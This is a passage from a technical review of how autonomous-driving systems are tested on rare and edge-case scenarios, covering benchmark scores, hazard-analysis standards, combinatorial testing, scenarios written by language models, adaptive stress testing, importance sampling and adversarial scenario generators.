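*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) led Waymo's 2025 challenge with an RFS of 7.99 on the hidden test set. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised the best result to 8.079, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) now has the highest published score, 8.135. Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and added a controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the path.

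These scores are close to the recorded driving's score, which Rowe and colleagues report as 8.13 on the validation set. Two general vision-language models with no driving training scored 5.4 and 5.6 on the same set. But a model that matches the recorded score doesn't necessarily drive as safely as the recorded car. The rated paths come from a prediction model, so even a safe recorded drive can lose points by falling between them. Rowe and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also used the RFS itself as a training reward, so some of their gains may come from learning to place paths inside the tolerance zones.

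Some weaker results are also hidden in the average. On the Spotlight scenes, the best score that Zheng and colleagues list is 7.251, from the smaller of their two models. The larger model has the better overall score but gets only 7.169 on these scenes. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports that the model best at staying inside the tolerance zones does so in 70.7% of validation scenes.

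Some evidence suggests that the raters' judgements are sound. *WOD-E2E* (2026), the supplement to the conference version of Waymo's paper, reports a simulation in which the car followed the rated paths exactly and other road users reacted to it. The path with the highest RFS was also the best by the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest average distance error. Because the car did not deviate from the rated paths, this supports the ratings more than it supports the tolerance around them.

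Seo and Joa also had Alpamayo 1.5 drive in a simulator built from real recordings, with a controller trained for that purpose. With the controller, the model completed 262 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, compared with 252 without it. These scenes are not Waymo's, but a model with a record score on unusual situations still failed in about one of every eight.

### Rare compared with what?

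To estimate how rare their scenes are, Xu and colleagues ran the search on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. The search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human review keeps 30% of what the search selects, which lowers the share to 0.03%. Waymo's challenge page gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports 0.03%.

That is about one mile in 3,100, so someone who drives 250 miles a week would cover such a mile roughly every twelve weeks. The 11 categories together are not especially rare, although a particular event within them, such as a deer at night, may be. The figure depends on Waymo's search rules, its reviewers and the cities where it drives.

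Whether a scenario counts as rare depends on the records it is compared with. When Motional expanded to Santa Monica, its cars encountered many pedestrians carrying surfboards. Such pedestrians are common there, but the company's earlier datasets, from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, had not included them. A tester who counted only Santa Monica miles would never have classed them as rare, even though they were new to the software.

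The result also depends on how finely the tester describes a scene. Hubert and colleagues try a version of their originality score that only counts the objects of each type, with "animal" as one type. A scene with two cars and an ostrich then has the same description as one with two cars and a dog, so if the dog scene is in the reference set, the ostrich scene scores as completely unoriginal.

Xu and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes from several driving datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. The top tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and the dataset as a whole scored well above the others. This is weaker evidence than the mileage, because the ratings are relative to whatever the model learned from its training data, and nobody can count how often a given kind of scene appeared there.

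### Events missing from the records

A complete log lets testers estimate how often an event happens, because it includes the ordinary miles too. If 6.4 million miles contain 12 encounters with deer, the rate is about 1.9 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 3.3. A curated collection doesn't allow this, since its makers have removed the ordinary miles. Huang and colleagues started from logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered, so the share of deer encounters in nuReasoning is weak evidence of how common they are on the road.

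Even with a complete log, the estimate is too low if the search misses events. Waymo's reviewers removed false finds from the 6,888 miles, but Xu and colleagues don't report a check of the 6.38 million miles the search rejected. Reviewing a random sample of those miles would help estimate how many it missed. If reviewers watched 10,000 and found 3 that belonged in the collection, the search would have missed about 1,900 miles, nearly as many as the 2,100 or so it found.

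The missed events may also differ from the ones found. Huang and colleagues include a clip only if the unusual thing changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This rule sensibly excludes the disco ball on the pavement, but also an ostrich that the car should have braked for and didn't, unless the car reacted later. A test collection built this way contains too few of the failures that testers most need to find.

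An event that is absent from 6.4 million miles of driving could still occur as often as once every 2.1 million miles, by the same approximation as in RAND's calculation. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drives about 50 million miles a quarter, would encounter it more than 20 times each quarter.

Judgements based on a log also share the weakness of log replay, since Waymo's raters compare every candidate path with what the other road users did in the recording. Huang and colleagues add labels for alternative actions, such as "unsafe" for failing to brake, which they describe as risk assessments, not observed outcomes. Before correction, the model that drafted the labels agreed with human experts in 76.11% of cases. Even when experts agree on a label, they may be wrong about how another road user, or an animal such as a deer, would have responded to the alternative action.

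## Scenarios devised by experts, and what practitioners report

Logs contain only events that a fleet has already encountered, so testers also invent scenarios. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015) describes how the company did this when it was still Google's self-driving car project. By then, its cars had driven about as far as a typical American adult drives in 90 years. A special team thought up situations that the cars might not have encountered in that distance.

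The team took odd things its members had seen as test drivers or on their way to work, made them odder, and acted them out on a private track. In one test, a person came out of a roadside portable toilet, either slowly or in one leap, while staff varied the car's speed, distance and position. Engineers could then vary the scene in a simulator, for example by making the person taller or changing the angle at which the person ran into the road. One idea could produce hundreds or thousands of tests this way.

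The team used the toilet to test whether the car copes when a person suddenly emerges from something that had looked like part of the roadside. A parked van or a tent would have worked as well. Waymo describes the method but doesn't report how often the car failed, so we can't tell from its account how well the method worked. The method also depends on what a few people happen to think of, so engineers have developed more systematic ones.

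### Layers and hazards

One method is to describe a scene in layers and change one layer at a time. Hubert and colleagues use five layers: the road, the structures around it, temporary changes to either, moving objects, and conditions such as weather and light. The model they adapted has a sixth, for digital information such as messages between vehicles. In the ostrich example, the layers might be a two-lane road, a farm fence, a gap in the fence, the ostrich with a van behind the car, and dusk. A tester can then ask what would be unusual in each layer, which is easier than inventing something odd from nothing. But the layers don't show which of the resulting scenes are dangerous.

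In hazard analysis under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, engineers combine a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Severity is how bad the injuries could be (0 to 3), exposure is how likely the car is to be in that situation (0 to 4), and controllability is how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm (0 to 3). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 such analyses from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. In one of them, the car is slowing down at 40 km/h near an intersection, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers gave it the highest severity and exposure ratings, but a controllability rating of only 1 because there was room to react.

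A table in the standard converts the ratings into a safety level. If none of the ratings is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality control is enough. The example adds up to 8, so it gets level B. If the same situation were rare enough to have an exposure rating of 1, the total would be 5 and no special safety requirement would apply. That is reasonable for a random fault in one car, which would have to coincide with the rare situation, but less reasonable for a software defect shared by a whole fleet, because the defect is always present.

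ISO 26262 also deals only with malfunctions. A car that fails to recognise an ostrich may be working as designed. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of danger. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain that ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. If the car would mishandle an ostrich and nobody has thought of ostriches, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. When a tester stages the encounter and the car fails, the scenario becomes known and hazardous, and once engineers fix the problem, it becomes known and safe. The disco ball on the pavement might be an unknown and safe scenario.

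ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify the conditions that trigger a failure, such as a tall two-legged animal in poor light, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. They can test known hazards directly, but for unknown ones they have to use methods such as randomised simulation, and they can't measure how many are left.

Another form of hazard analysis, called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), starts with an unsafe action, such as braking too late, and works back to the circumstances that could cause it. The analyst can ask why the car might fail to brake for a solid object without having to think of a specific one, such as an ostrich. Hodge and colleagues point out that STPA can produce a very large number of scenarios, and that only a small portion are edge cases.

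### Testing combinations

Even a short list of conditions has more combinations than anyone can test. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Take the four conditions in Koopman's corner case. If each can be present or absent, there are 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair:

| Test | Ice | Low sun | Heavy traffic | Pedestrian |
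|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

For any two columns, the table contains all four possibilities: both present, both absent, and each without the other. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions have more than a million combinations, but eight tests can cover every pair.

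The method works well if most failures need only one or two conditions. However, the five tests never combine all four conditions, so a car that fails only in the full corner case would pass them all. Testers could require every set of three conditions instead, which takes eight tests, but those eight can still omit the full combination. The method also can't find a failure caused by something that isn't in the table, such as an ostrich.

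Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) use a more realistic set of conditions in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated pedestrians and cyclists crossing in front of a car and varied the car's speed (7 values), the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed (5), the angle of approach (8), the starting distance (9) and the time of appearance (6), which gives 15,120 combinations. Covering every pair of values from different conditions takes at least 72 tests, because distance and angle alone have 9 × 8 pairs, and a standard construction needs no more than 81. Each test includes only one combination of the two speeds and the distance, so 81 tests can cover at most 81 of the 315 such combinations, or about a quarter.

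Chandra Shekar and Arab ran more than 1,000 scenarios and report 100% coverage of the parameter space. By their index, this means only that each individual value appeared in at least one test, which nine well-chosen tests could achieve. They also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, such as a high speed with little time before a collision. This figure is more informative, although it depends on which combinations they identified.

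### Language models as scenario authors

Researchers have also begun asking language models to propose scenarios. Hubert and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro descriptions of ten real driving scenes and told it to turn each into an edge case by rewriting a single layer. They asked for ten versions of every layer, or 500 scenarios per experiment. In one, the model added a truck and a mattress to an ordinary street.

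They judged novelty with their originality score, where lower means more original. For moving objects, the average was 0.89 with a loosely worded prompt and 0.84 with one that specified the details to include. No two descriptions in their experiments scored below 0.7, so the usable range is narrow. Gemini also tended to drop or merge the ordinary traffic, and the average number of moving objects fell from 6.4 to 2.7 per scene. A scene can therefore look original partly because it has lost its other cars. Losing them also makes the scene a worse test, since a mattress is harder to avoid when there are cars in the next lane.

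Hubert and colleagues kept most of each scene unchanged in the hope that it would stay coherent, but they didn't have people rate whether the scenarios were plausible. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that researchers who do check plausibility often look at selected examples. The earlier reviews that Zhou and colleagues compared all described the lack of standard measures of scenario quality as a major problem.

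Hodge and colleagues went further and ran their scenarios in a simulation, where a robot in a circular room has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model received written descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, and proposed layouts. A second model criticised each layout, and the first then revised it. The researchers used two different models because a single model tended to approve its own work. They also listed recent layouts in the prompt and asked for something different. The program used the simulation results to decide whether to vary a layout or try a new one.

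The written descriptions helped keep the layouts valid. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the room, the model proposed obstacles larger than allowed. Without the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point. Even with both descriptions, some layouts had more than the maximum of ten obstacles.

They compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each layout 50 times. The robot completed about 80% of runs in the random layouts and a smaller share in those the language models generated. One of the hardest layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start and caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. The tests also showed that the robot doesn't detect that it is stuck when it is boxed in, so it keeps trying until time runs out or it pushes an obstacle aside.

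The comparison is less favourable to the language models than it looks, because their layouts usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles. The random layouts had anywhere from 1 to 20 tiles and often fewer obstacles, so they were easier on average. A fairer test would give the random layouts the same numbers of obstacles and tiles. The models also tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions and in neat shapes such as circles, lines and diamonds, while the random layouts covered the floor more evenly. Hodge and colleagues sensibly recommend using both kinds of layout.

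Language models can also help after a hazard analysis by turning its written scenarios into simulator programs. Chandra Shekar and Arab used one this way and checked 200 of the programs. They report that 94.2% had correct syntax and 91.5% matched the description, although 94.2% of 200 is not a whole number. The hazard analysis had already supplied the ideas for the scenarios, so these figures measure only how well the model translated them.

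Judging the hazards themselves was much harder for the models that Wu and colleagues tested. The researchers gave nine recent models the malfunction and the driving situation, along with three solved examples, and compared the answers with those of certified safety engineers. On the final safety level, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261, where 1 is perfect and each level counts equally regardless of how common it is. A few simple hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

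Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made some dangerous errors more common. Of the cases that engineers had placed at level A, B or C, the models wrongly dismissed 14.9% as needing no special safety requirement. With written reasoning, this rose to 41.0%.

The models usually identified who was at risk but left out details that affect the danger, such as a curve, a slippery surface or nearby traffic. The best score for matching the engineers' account of how the accident would unfold was only 0.200 out of 1. This score may exaggerate the weakness. In one published example, the engineers mention a downhill road that the scenario summary leaves out, so the model may never have been told about it. The study also covers only one type of malfunction. Even so, a language model's list of hazards seems more useful for giving engineers ideas than for deciding which hazards to ignore.

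### What practitioners report

For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 people who test or study autonomous driving systems, 59% of them at research institutes. Their questionnaire had 107 questions. Lou, Deng and colleagues had put 31 questions to a similar number of people for *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022).

Testers still commonly invent scenarios. Among those who test a whole driving system built from separate modules, about 72% said they use scenarios based on expert knowledge, and most of them worked in industry. Only 13% of participants disagreed that their current testing methods meet their requirements.

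When asked to explain their ratings, however, many described gaps. A lack of variety in corner cases came up in 43 of the 73 answers (58.90%), and differences between simulation and reality came up in 37 (50.68%). These percentages are shares of the answers, not of the 100 participants. One respondent wanted tests with pedestrians stepping out in a blizzard. Another wanted tests in which a car driving fast through heavy fog at night meets a black animal crossing the road. That scenario combines four conditions, so tests that cover only pairs of conditions could easily miss it.

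Respondents were also sceptical of scenarios written by language models. In 16 of what appear to be 21 answers on the subject, respondents called these scenarios inaccurate. Liao and colleagues' examples include cars that accelerate instantly from 0 to 100 mph and a car that stops at an intersection but is still described as moving forward. One respondent said it took repeated corrections to get a satisfactory scenario. These answers concern models from 2025 or earlier, and most of the critics were researchers.

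The sample limits what we can conclude from the survey. Liao and colleagues sent 5,200 emails, mostly to addresses found through the software site GitHub, and received 206 responses. They kept the 90 they considered complete and high-quality, and added ten from a pilot among their own contacts. People who are unhappy with their tools may have been more likely to reply. The researchers also asked directly about shortcomings in some follow-up questions, which makes complaints more likely. How many people wrote the 73 answers is unclear, since the paper gives the number of follow-up participants as 27.

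A more basic weakness of self-reports is that testers may not know which missing scenarios would make their car fail, even if they know which ones they would like to have. The survey is decent evidence that practitioners worry about corner cases, but much weaker evidence that corner cases account for most of the failures their tests miss.

### Listing what nobody has imagined

The respondents' examples also illustrate the main objection to scenarios devised by experts, which is that a team can add a black animal in the fog to its tests only if someone can describe it. The more worrying cases are those that nobody on the team could have described, and the developers may have overlooked the same ones when they built the car.

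People often reply that experts don't have to name every object, because they can define categories by size and movement. A requirement to slow down for any "large unknown moving object" applies to an ostrich even if nobody has thought of one. Similarly, the list of moving objects in the template Hubert and colleagues use ends with "other".

This works better for writing requirements than for testing them. To test the category, testers still have to choose particular objects. Suppose the car stops for a simulated moose, a loose horse and a rolling barrel. If it stops because a laser scanner detected something solid in its lane, it will probably stop for an ostrich too. But if it responds only to objects that its camera software recognises, passing these three tests is weak evidence that it will stop for a fourth object. Testers therefore need to know how the car detects things, or at least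 to use objects that its developers didn't choose.

The categories can also leave gaps. An ostrich lying in the road is large but not moving, and a cable hanging across the road at windscreen height is neither large nor moving. Widening the category to "anything unfamiliar" would cover both, but the car might then brake hard for steam or a drifting plastic sheet. A practitioner in the survey by Liao and colleagues warned that a car can achieve a low collision rate in tests by braking hard too often, which may lead to rear-end collisions on the road.

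A company could test how well its experts anticipate what its cars will encounter. It would fix its list of scenario categories on a certain date, then count how many of the fleet's next hundred surprises fit one of them. It would also have to count how many of those the car handled safely, because a category as broad as "other" fits every surprise.

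## Searching for failures automatically in simulation

A search program can find dangerous situations without anyone describing them beforehand. Testers specify what can vary, such as how a pedestrian moves or how wrong the car's sensors are, and the program runs the simulator repeatedly to look for combinations that make the car fail.

Testers use such programs to find faults to fix and to estimate how often a car will fail on the road, and these purposes call for different methods. Engineers need only one clear example of a fault to fix it. To estimate the failure rate, they have to sample every important kind of failure and know how probable each one is. Testers can't estimate the crash rate from fifty simulated crashes unless they also know how much more likely the program made those crashes than they would be on the road.

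### Finding a likely path to failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method of searching for failures that favours the more likely ones. A search algorithm controls the disturbances, which are anything random in the simulation, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other road users. The system under test runs unchanged. The algorithm earns a reward for reaching a failure, and the reward is higher if the sequence of events leading to it was likely.

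Likelihood matters because a simulator can nearly always produce some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, but such a crash teaches engineers little about the car they are testing.

Many simulators also don't expose their internal state, which makes it hard to go back to a promising moment and try something else. Lee and colleagues solve this by having the algorithm choose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. It builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more runs on the branches that have done well, while still trying those it has explored less often.

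Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a pedestrian crossing. Their reward has three parts:

- 0 if the car hits the pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out without a collision
- −log(1 + M) at every other time step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the expected one, allowing for how much each quantity normally varies. If only one quantity is disturbed, M is the number of standard deviations it is from its expected value.

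In one test, a car approaches the crossing at 25 mph, and a pedestrian 2 metres from the middle of the nearer lane walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. At each step the algorithm chooses six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, two for each. All six have an expected value of zero, so the algorithm incurs no penalty when the pedestrian walks steadily and the car's measurements are perfect.

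Suppose the first run ends with the car 3 metres from the pedestrian, for a final penalty of −13,000. A run that ends 1 metre away gets −11,000, so the algorithm learns to bring the two closer even before it has found a collision. The penalties for disturbances are much smaller. A step with M = 5 subtracts log 6, or about 1.8, so a hundred such steps subtract only about 180. Any collision therefore scores better than any miss, and the highest-scoring collision is the one that needs the least unusual behaviour.

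The algorithm found collisions by exploiting a weakness in the car's software, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road and so could react too late to someone who moved quickly from the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew that this simple driving model was unsafe and used it to show that the search works, so the result is not evidence about real driverless cars. When they replaced the tree search with a neural network, it found collisions that were more likely to occur and needed fewer simulator steps.

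However, their reward can rank failures in the wrong order because M is only a stand-in for probability. The penalty is 1.6 for one step with M = 4 and 2.8 in total for four steps with M = 1, so the single large disturbance gets the higher reward. Under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues assume, the four small disturbances are about 400 times as likely.

A version for aircraft avoids this problem by using the logarithm of the probability itself. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes its use on ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two planes pass within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Lee and colleagues obtained prototypes from the US aviation regulator while the software was still in development, and searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions in encounters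 between two or three aircraft. They reported their results to the development team.

They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They ran simulations of the two in parallel and rewarded the algorithm for finding scenarios in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. This is a useful way to test a software update, since engineers mainly want to know what the new version has made worse. It is also harder than testing one system alone, because failures that only one system suffers are rarer.

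Like combinatorial testing, these searches can only vary the quantities they are given. At the pedestrian crossing, changing the six numbers can produce a sudden sprint but can't add an ostrich to the scene.

### Estimating how often failures occur

The most likely path to failure doesn't reveal the failure rate, since thousands of less likely paths may together contribute more risk. The obvious way to estimate the rate is to let the traffic model run unchanged and count the failures. If a run fails with probability p, the standard error after n runs, as a fraction of the true rate, is

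√((1 − p) / (np)).

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires an expected number of failures, np, of about 100, so the test needs about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation and giving each one less weight in the result. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in one of every 1,000 runs under the traffic model, and the testers raise this to one in two. A run with such a pedestrian then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A run without one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In general, the estimate is

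p̂ = (1/n) Σ w<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>,

where c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, and the weight w<sub>i</sub> is the probability of that run's conditions under the traffic model divided by their probability in the test. If the test makes a situation 500 times as common, each occurrence counts for 1/500 as much, so the estimate is still right on average.

In the ideal case, the testers raise all failures by the same factor. If one run in ten now fails instead of one in a million, every failure has a weight of 1/100,000. The relative error depends on the new failure probability, q = 0.1, so

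√((1 − q) / (nq)) = 0.1, which gives n = 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 900.

The test now needs 900 runs instead of 100 million.

The saving is smaller, and the result can be badly misleading, if the test raises the probability of some failures much more than that of others. Suppose half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from a kind of failure that the test produces only once in 100,000 runs. Over 99% of 900-run tests will miss it and put the failure rate at about half its true value, with no sign of the mistake in the results. If the failure turns up once, its weight is so large that the estimate will be more than 50 times too high.

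A mistake in the traffic model is worse, because more runs don't correct it. If every failure involves a pedestrian stepping out, and the model makes this happen once in 1,000 runs when it should be once in 200, the estimated failure rate will be a fifth of the true one. Small mistakes can also multiply. If a failure requires ten moves in succession and the model overstates the probability of each by 20%, the estimate will be about six times too high.

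In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of traffic model affects a tested car's collision rate. They started simulations from recorded traffic scenes and always used the same simple model to drive the tested car. The car was in a collision in 0.3% of scenes when the same model drove the other vehicles, and in 3.8% when a more aggressive model drove them. A company that simulated only the first kind of traffic could underestimate its collision rate by a factor of about twelve.

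He and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the real failure rate by adding three errors to the simulated rate: the sampling error, the error from differences between the simulated and real vehicle, and the error from differences between the simulated and real surroundings. In an invented example, a simulated rate of 2 per 10 million and errors of 1, 1 and 4 per 10 million give a limit of 8 per 10 million. More runs can remove only the sampling error, so even unlimited computing power would leave a limit of about 7 per 10 million. The other two errors are hard to quantify, and He and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

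### Learning where to look

Importance sampling works well only if the testers know which situations to make more common. When failures are rare, a program has few examples to learn this from.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, deal with the shortage of failures by learning from weaker agents. They tested a simulated car that had to avoid hitting the walls of a track, and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After training on about 300,000 attempts, a typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 attempts. Earlier versions fell much more often, and the researchers used their existing training records to train a neural network that predicts how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting pose or on a given track.

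To find a failure, the program samples many possible starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the agent from there. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Agent | Purpose | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
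| Car | Estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | Estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor helps far more with finding failures than with measuring their rate. Uesato and colleagues report that, for the humanoid, it cut the runs needed to find a failure by a factor of 3,100, but the runs needed to estimate the rate by a factor of only 34. To find a failure, the program can test the starting pose with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the rate, it must also sample less risky poses, which are more numerous and may account for much of the total risk. In theory, the best strategy is to boost the frequency of each starting condition in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. A pose with a 1% chance of a fall therefore gets ten times the boost of a pose with a 0.01% chance, not a hundred times.

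The saving in time is also smaller than the saving in runs. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall, while the predictor took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training. Including training, the method was 61 times faster.

The predictor also helped to choose between agents. In random tests of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell, so the results gave no way to rank those 36. Guided testing exposed the weaker ones and made it possible to select a version that was more than three times as reliable.

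The method depends on strong agents failing in much the same way as weak ones, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments show one way this can go wrong. When they simply repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, they found no falls for one of the five humanoids, because the agent had learned to cope with those poses but not with every other pose. An agent can also acquire a new fault late in training. For example, an early version of a self-driving car might stop for every bird, while a later one learns to keep going because pigeons fly away. The later version might then drive towards an ostrich, a failure that would not appear in the earlier version's records.

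In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained the surrounding simulated drivers to learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, then used importance weights to correct the crash rate for the added danger. Because critical moments are rare, they removed the uncritical ones from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They report that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

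They also tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, where it responded to virtual vehicles that could cut in dangerously without putting anyone at risk. In He and colleagues' terms, a test like this reduces the error from simulating the car's own movements, but not the error in the traffic model, which still determines how often vehicles cut in.

### What a high crash rate measures

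More recent programs use learned models to generate dangerous scenarios. The failure rates reported for them in 2026 range from under 1% to almost 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the cars they test and the crashes they count.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest collision rates in *ScenePilot*. Their program trains an adversarial vehicle to cause trouble in eight kinds of traffic situation, such as lane changes and left turns across oncoming traffic. On average, 89.3% of its scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the strongest of the seven earlier generators they tested.

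But the tested cars' three learned controllers received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. They couldn't detect vehicles approaching from the side, so some collisions with those vehicles were to be expected.

Ruan and colleagues also ran 100 left-turn scenarios on more capable systems. With ScenePilot, TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, crashed in 16% of them, while one of the simple controllers crashed in 88%. With an older generator, KING, TransFuser crashed in 4% and the simple controller in 96%. Across all seven systems tested, the average crash rate was 49% with ScenePilot and 38% with KING. ScenePilot therefore seems to be the better generator for most systems, but the crash rate depended much more on the system tested than on the generator.

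Wu and colleagues' generator, AdvScene, adds one vehicle to the starting scene and chooses its position, speed and destination. It then leaves an ordinary driving model in control, rather than making anyone drive aggressively. The researchers chose this approach because many recorded scenes offer little chance of an interaction. In a large Waymo dataset, the recording car never moves in 20% of the clips, and in 30% no other road user is within 10 metres at the start.

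In the AdvScene evaluation, a collision counts as the tested car's fault if the car's front edge hit something while it was moving faster than 0.5 metres per second. Across 12 combinations of driving models, such collisions occurred in 0.97% of AdvScene's scenarios and 0.15% of recorded scenes. A rival generator, SceneControl, caused more than twice as many collisions overall (9.07% of scenarios against 4.20%), but the tested car was at fault in only 0.87% of scenarios. A tester who counted every collision would have preferred SceneControl, although most of its collisions were not the car's fault and so reveal little about it.

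The rule for assigning fault is crude. A car is at fault if it runs into a vehicle that has just cut in front of it, but not if it changes lanes into the side of another vehicle without its front edge making contact. AdvScene also has to train against each driving model separately, and Wu and colleagues found that what it learns about one model's failures doesn't transfer to other models.

A crash rate can also reflect the scenario generator rather than the driving system. *AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn instructions such as "cut in and cause a rear-end collision" into simulated motorway traffic. The requested vehicles collided in 86% of cases, compared with 83% and 69% for two earlier methods. However, the language model planned the movements of both cars, including the one that a driving system would normally control, so the 86% measures how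 well the generator follows instructions. A tester would still have to let an independent driving system control that car to find out whether the system could avoid the crash.

Some generators are also designed to produce scenarios for retraining. When Ruan and colleagues retrained one of their simple controllers on ScenePilot's scenarios, its collision rate on routes kept out of training fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Retraining on ChatScene's scenarios lowered it to 13.4%. ChatScene did better on obstacles on a straight road, where the controller retrained on its scenarios crashed in 5% of cases, compared with 20% for the one retrained on ScenePilot's.

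*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first tries to diagnose why a driving model fails. It looks for signs such as attention to irrelevant parts of the image, uncertainty about which way to steer, and sudden changes of control. A vision-language model turns these signs into a diagnosis, and a language model then designs scenarios around it. Before retraining, four driving models completed 22% to 37% of the test scenarios without an infraction. After retraining, they completed 86% to 93%, compared with 58% to 70% for the best competing method.

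Both studies drew their test scenarios from the generators they were comparing, so the pesticide paradox applies. The retrained cars have become much better at handling the kinds of trouble these generators produce, which may not include the next unusual situation on a real road.

### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

A program that is rewarded for crashes will tend to cause them in whatever way is easiest. Simulated drivers may accelerate faster than a real car can, or swerve too late for any driver to respond. Engineers who try to prevent these crashes may end up with a car that brakes too readily.

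Adaptive stress testing discourages such crashes by penalising unlikely behaviour, but the penalty is only as good as the model of what is likely. Koren and colleagues assume that a pedestrian on average holds a steady course, with small random changes in speed and direction. They recognise that a more realistic model would consider where the pedestrian is and how attentive they are. A child chasing a ball changes speed and direction sharply, so their model would rate this movement as almost as unlikely as an impossible one. The penalty can therefore steer the search away from realistic edge cases as well as impossible behaviour.

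ScenePilot instead checks whether the crash was physically avoidable. At each moment, it calculates whether the tested car could still escape by braking or steering instantly and as hard as physics allows. Training pushes the adversarial vehicle to create more danger while an escape is possible, but to restore the car's room to escape when that room is almost gone. Ruan and colleagues check every moment because an average could hide a brief period that made the crash unavoidable. They report that ScenePilot's scenarios contained fewer moments with no physically possible escape than ChatScene's, excluding the last 0.8 seconds before impact, when the crash is already unavoidable.

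Do and colleagues filter out impossible movements too, and they also require the other traffic to obey the rules of the road. Their stated aim is to exclude crashes that no driver could prevent, such as one caused by a vehicle forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic. But people do sometimes drive the wrong way, and "wrong-way driver" is one of the five categories in the paper's own tests. A car may have plenty of time to move aside for a wrong-way driver, so requiring other traffic to obey the law will exclude some avoidable crashes, including some of the best edge cases.

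No driver reacts instantly, so it may be unreasonable to expect a driver to avoid every crash that is physically avoidable. Testers can therefore compare the car with a model of an attentive human. Waymo has used one called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict.

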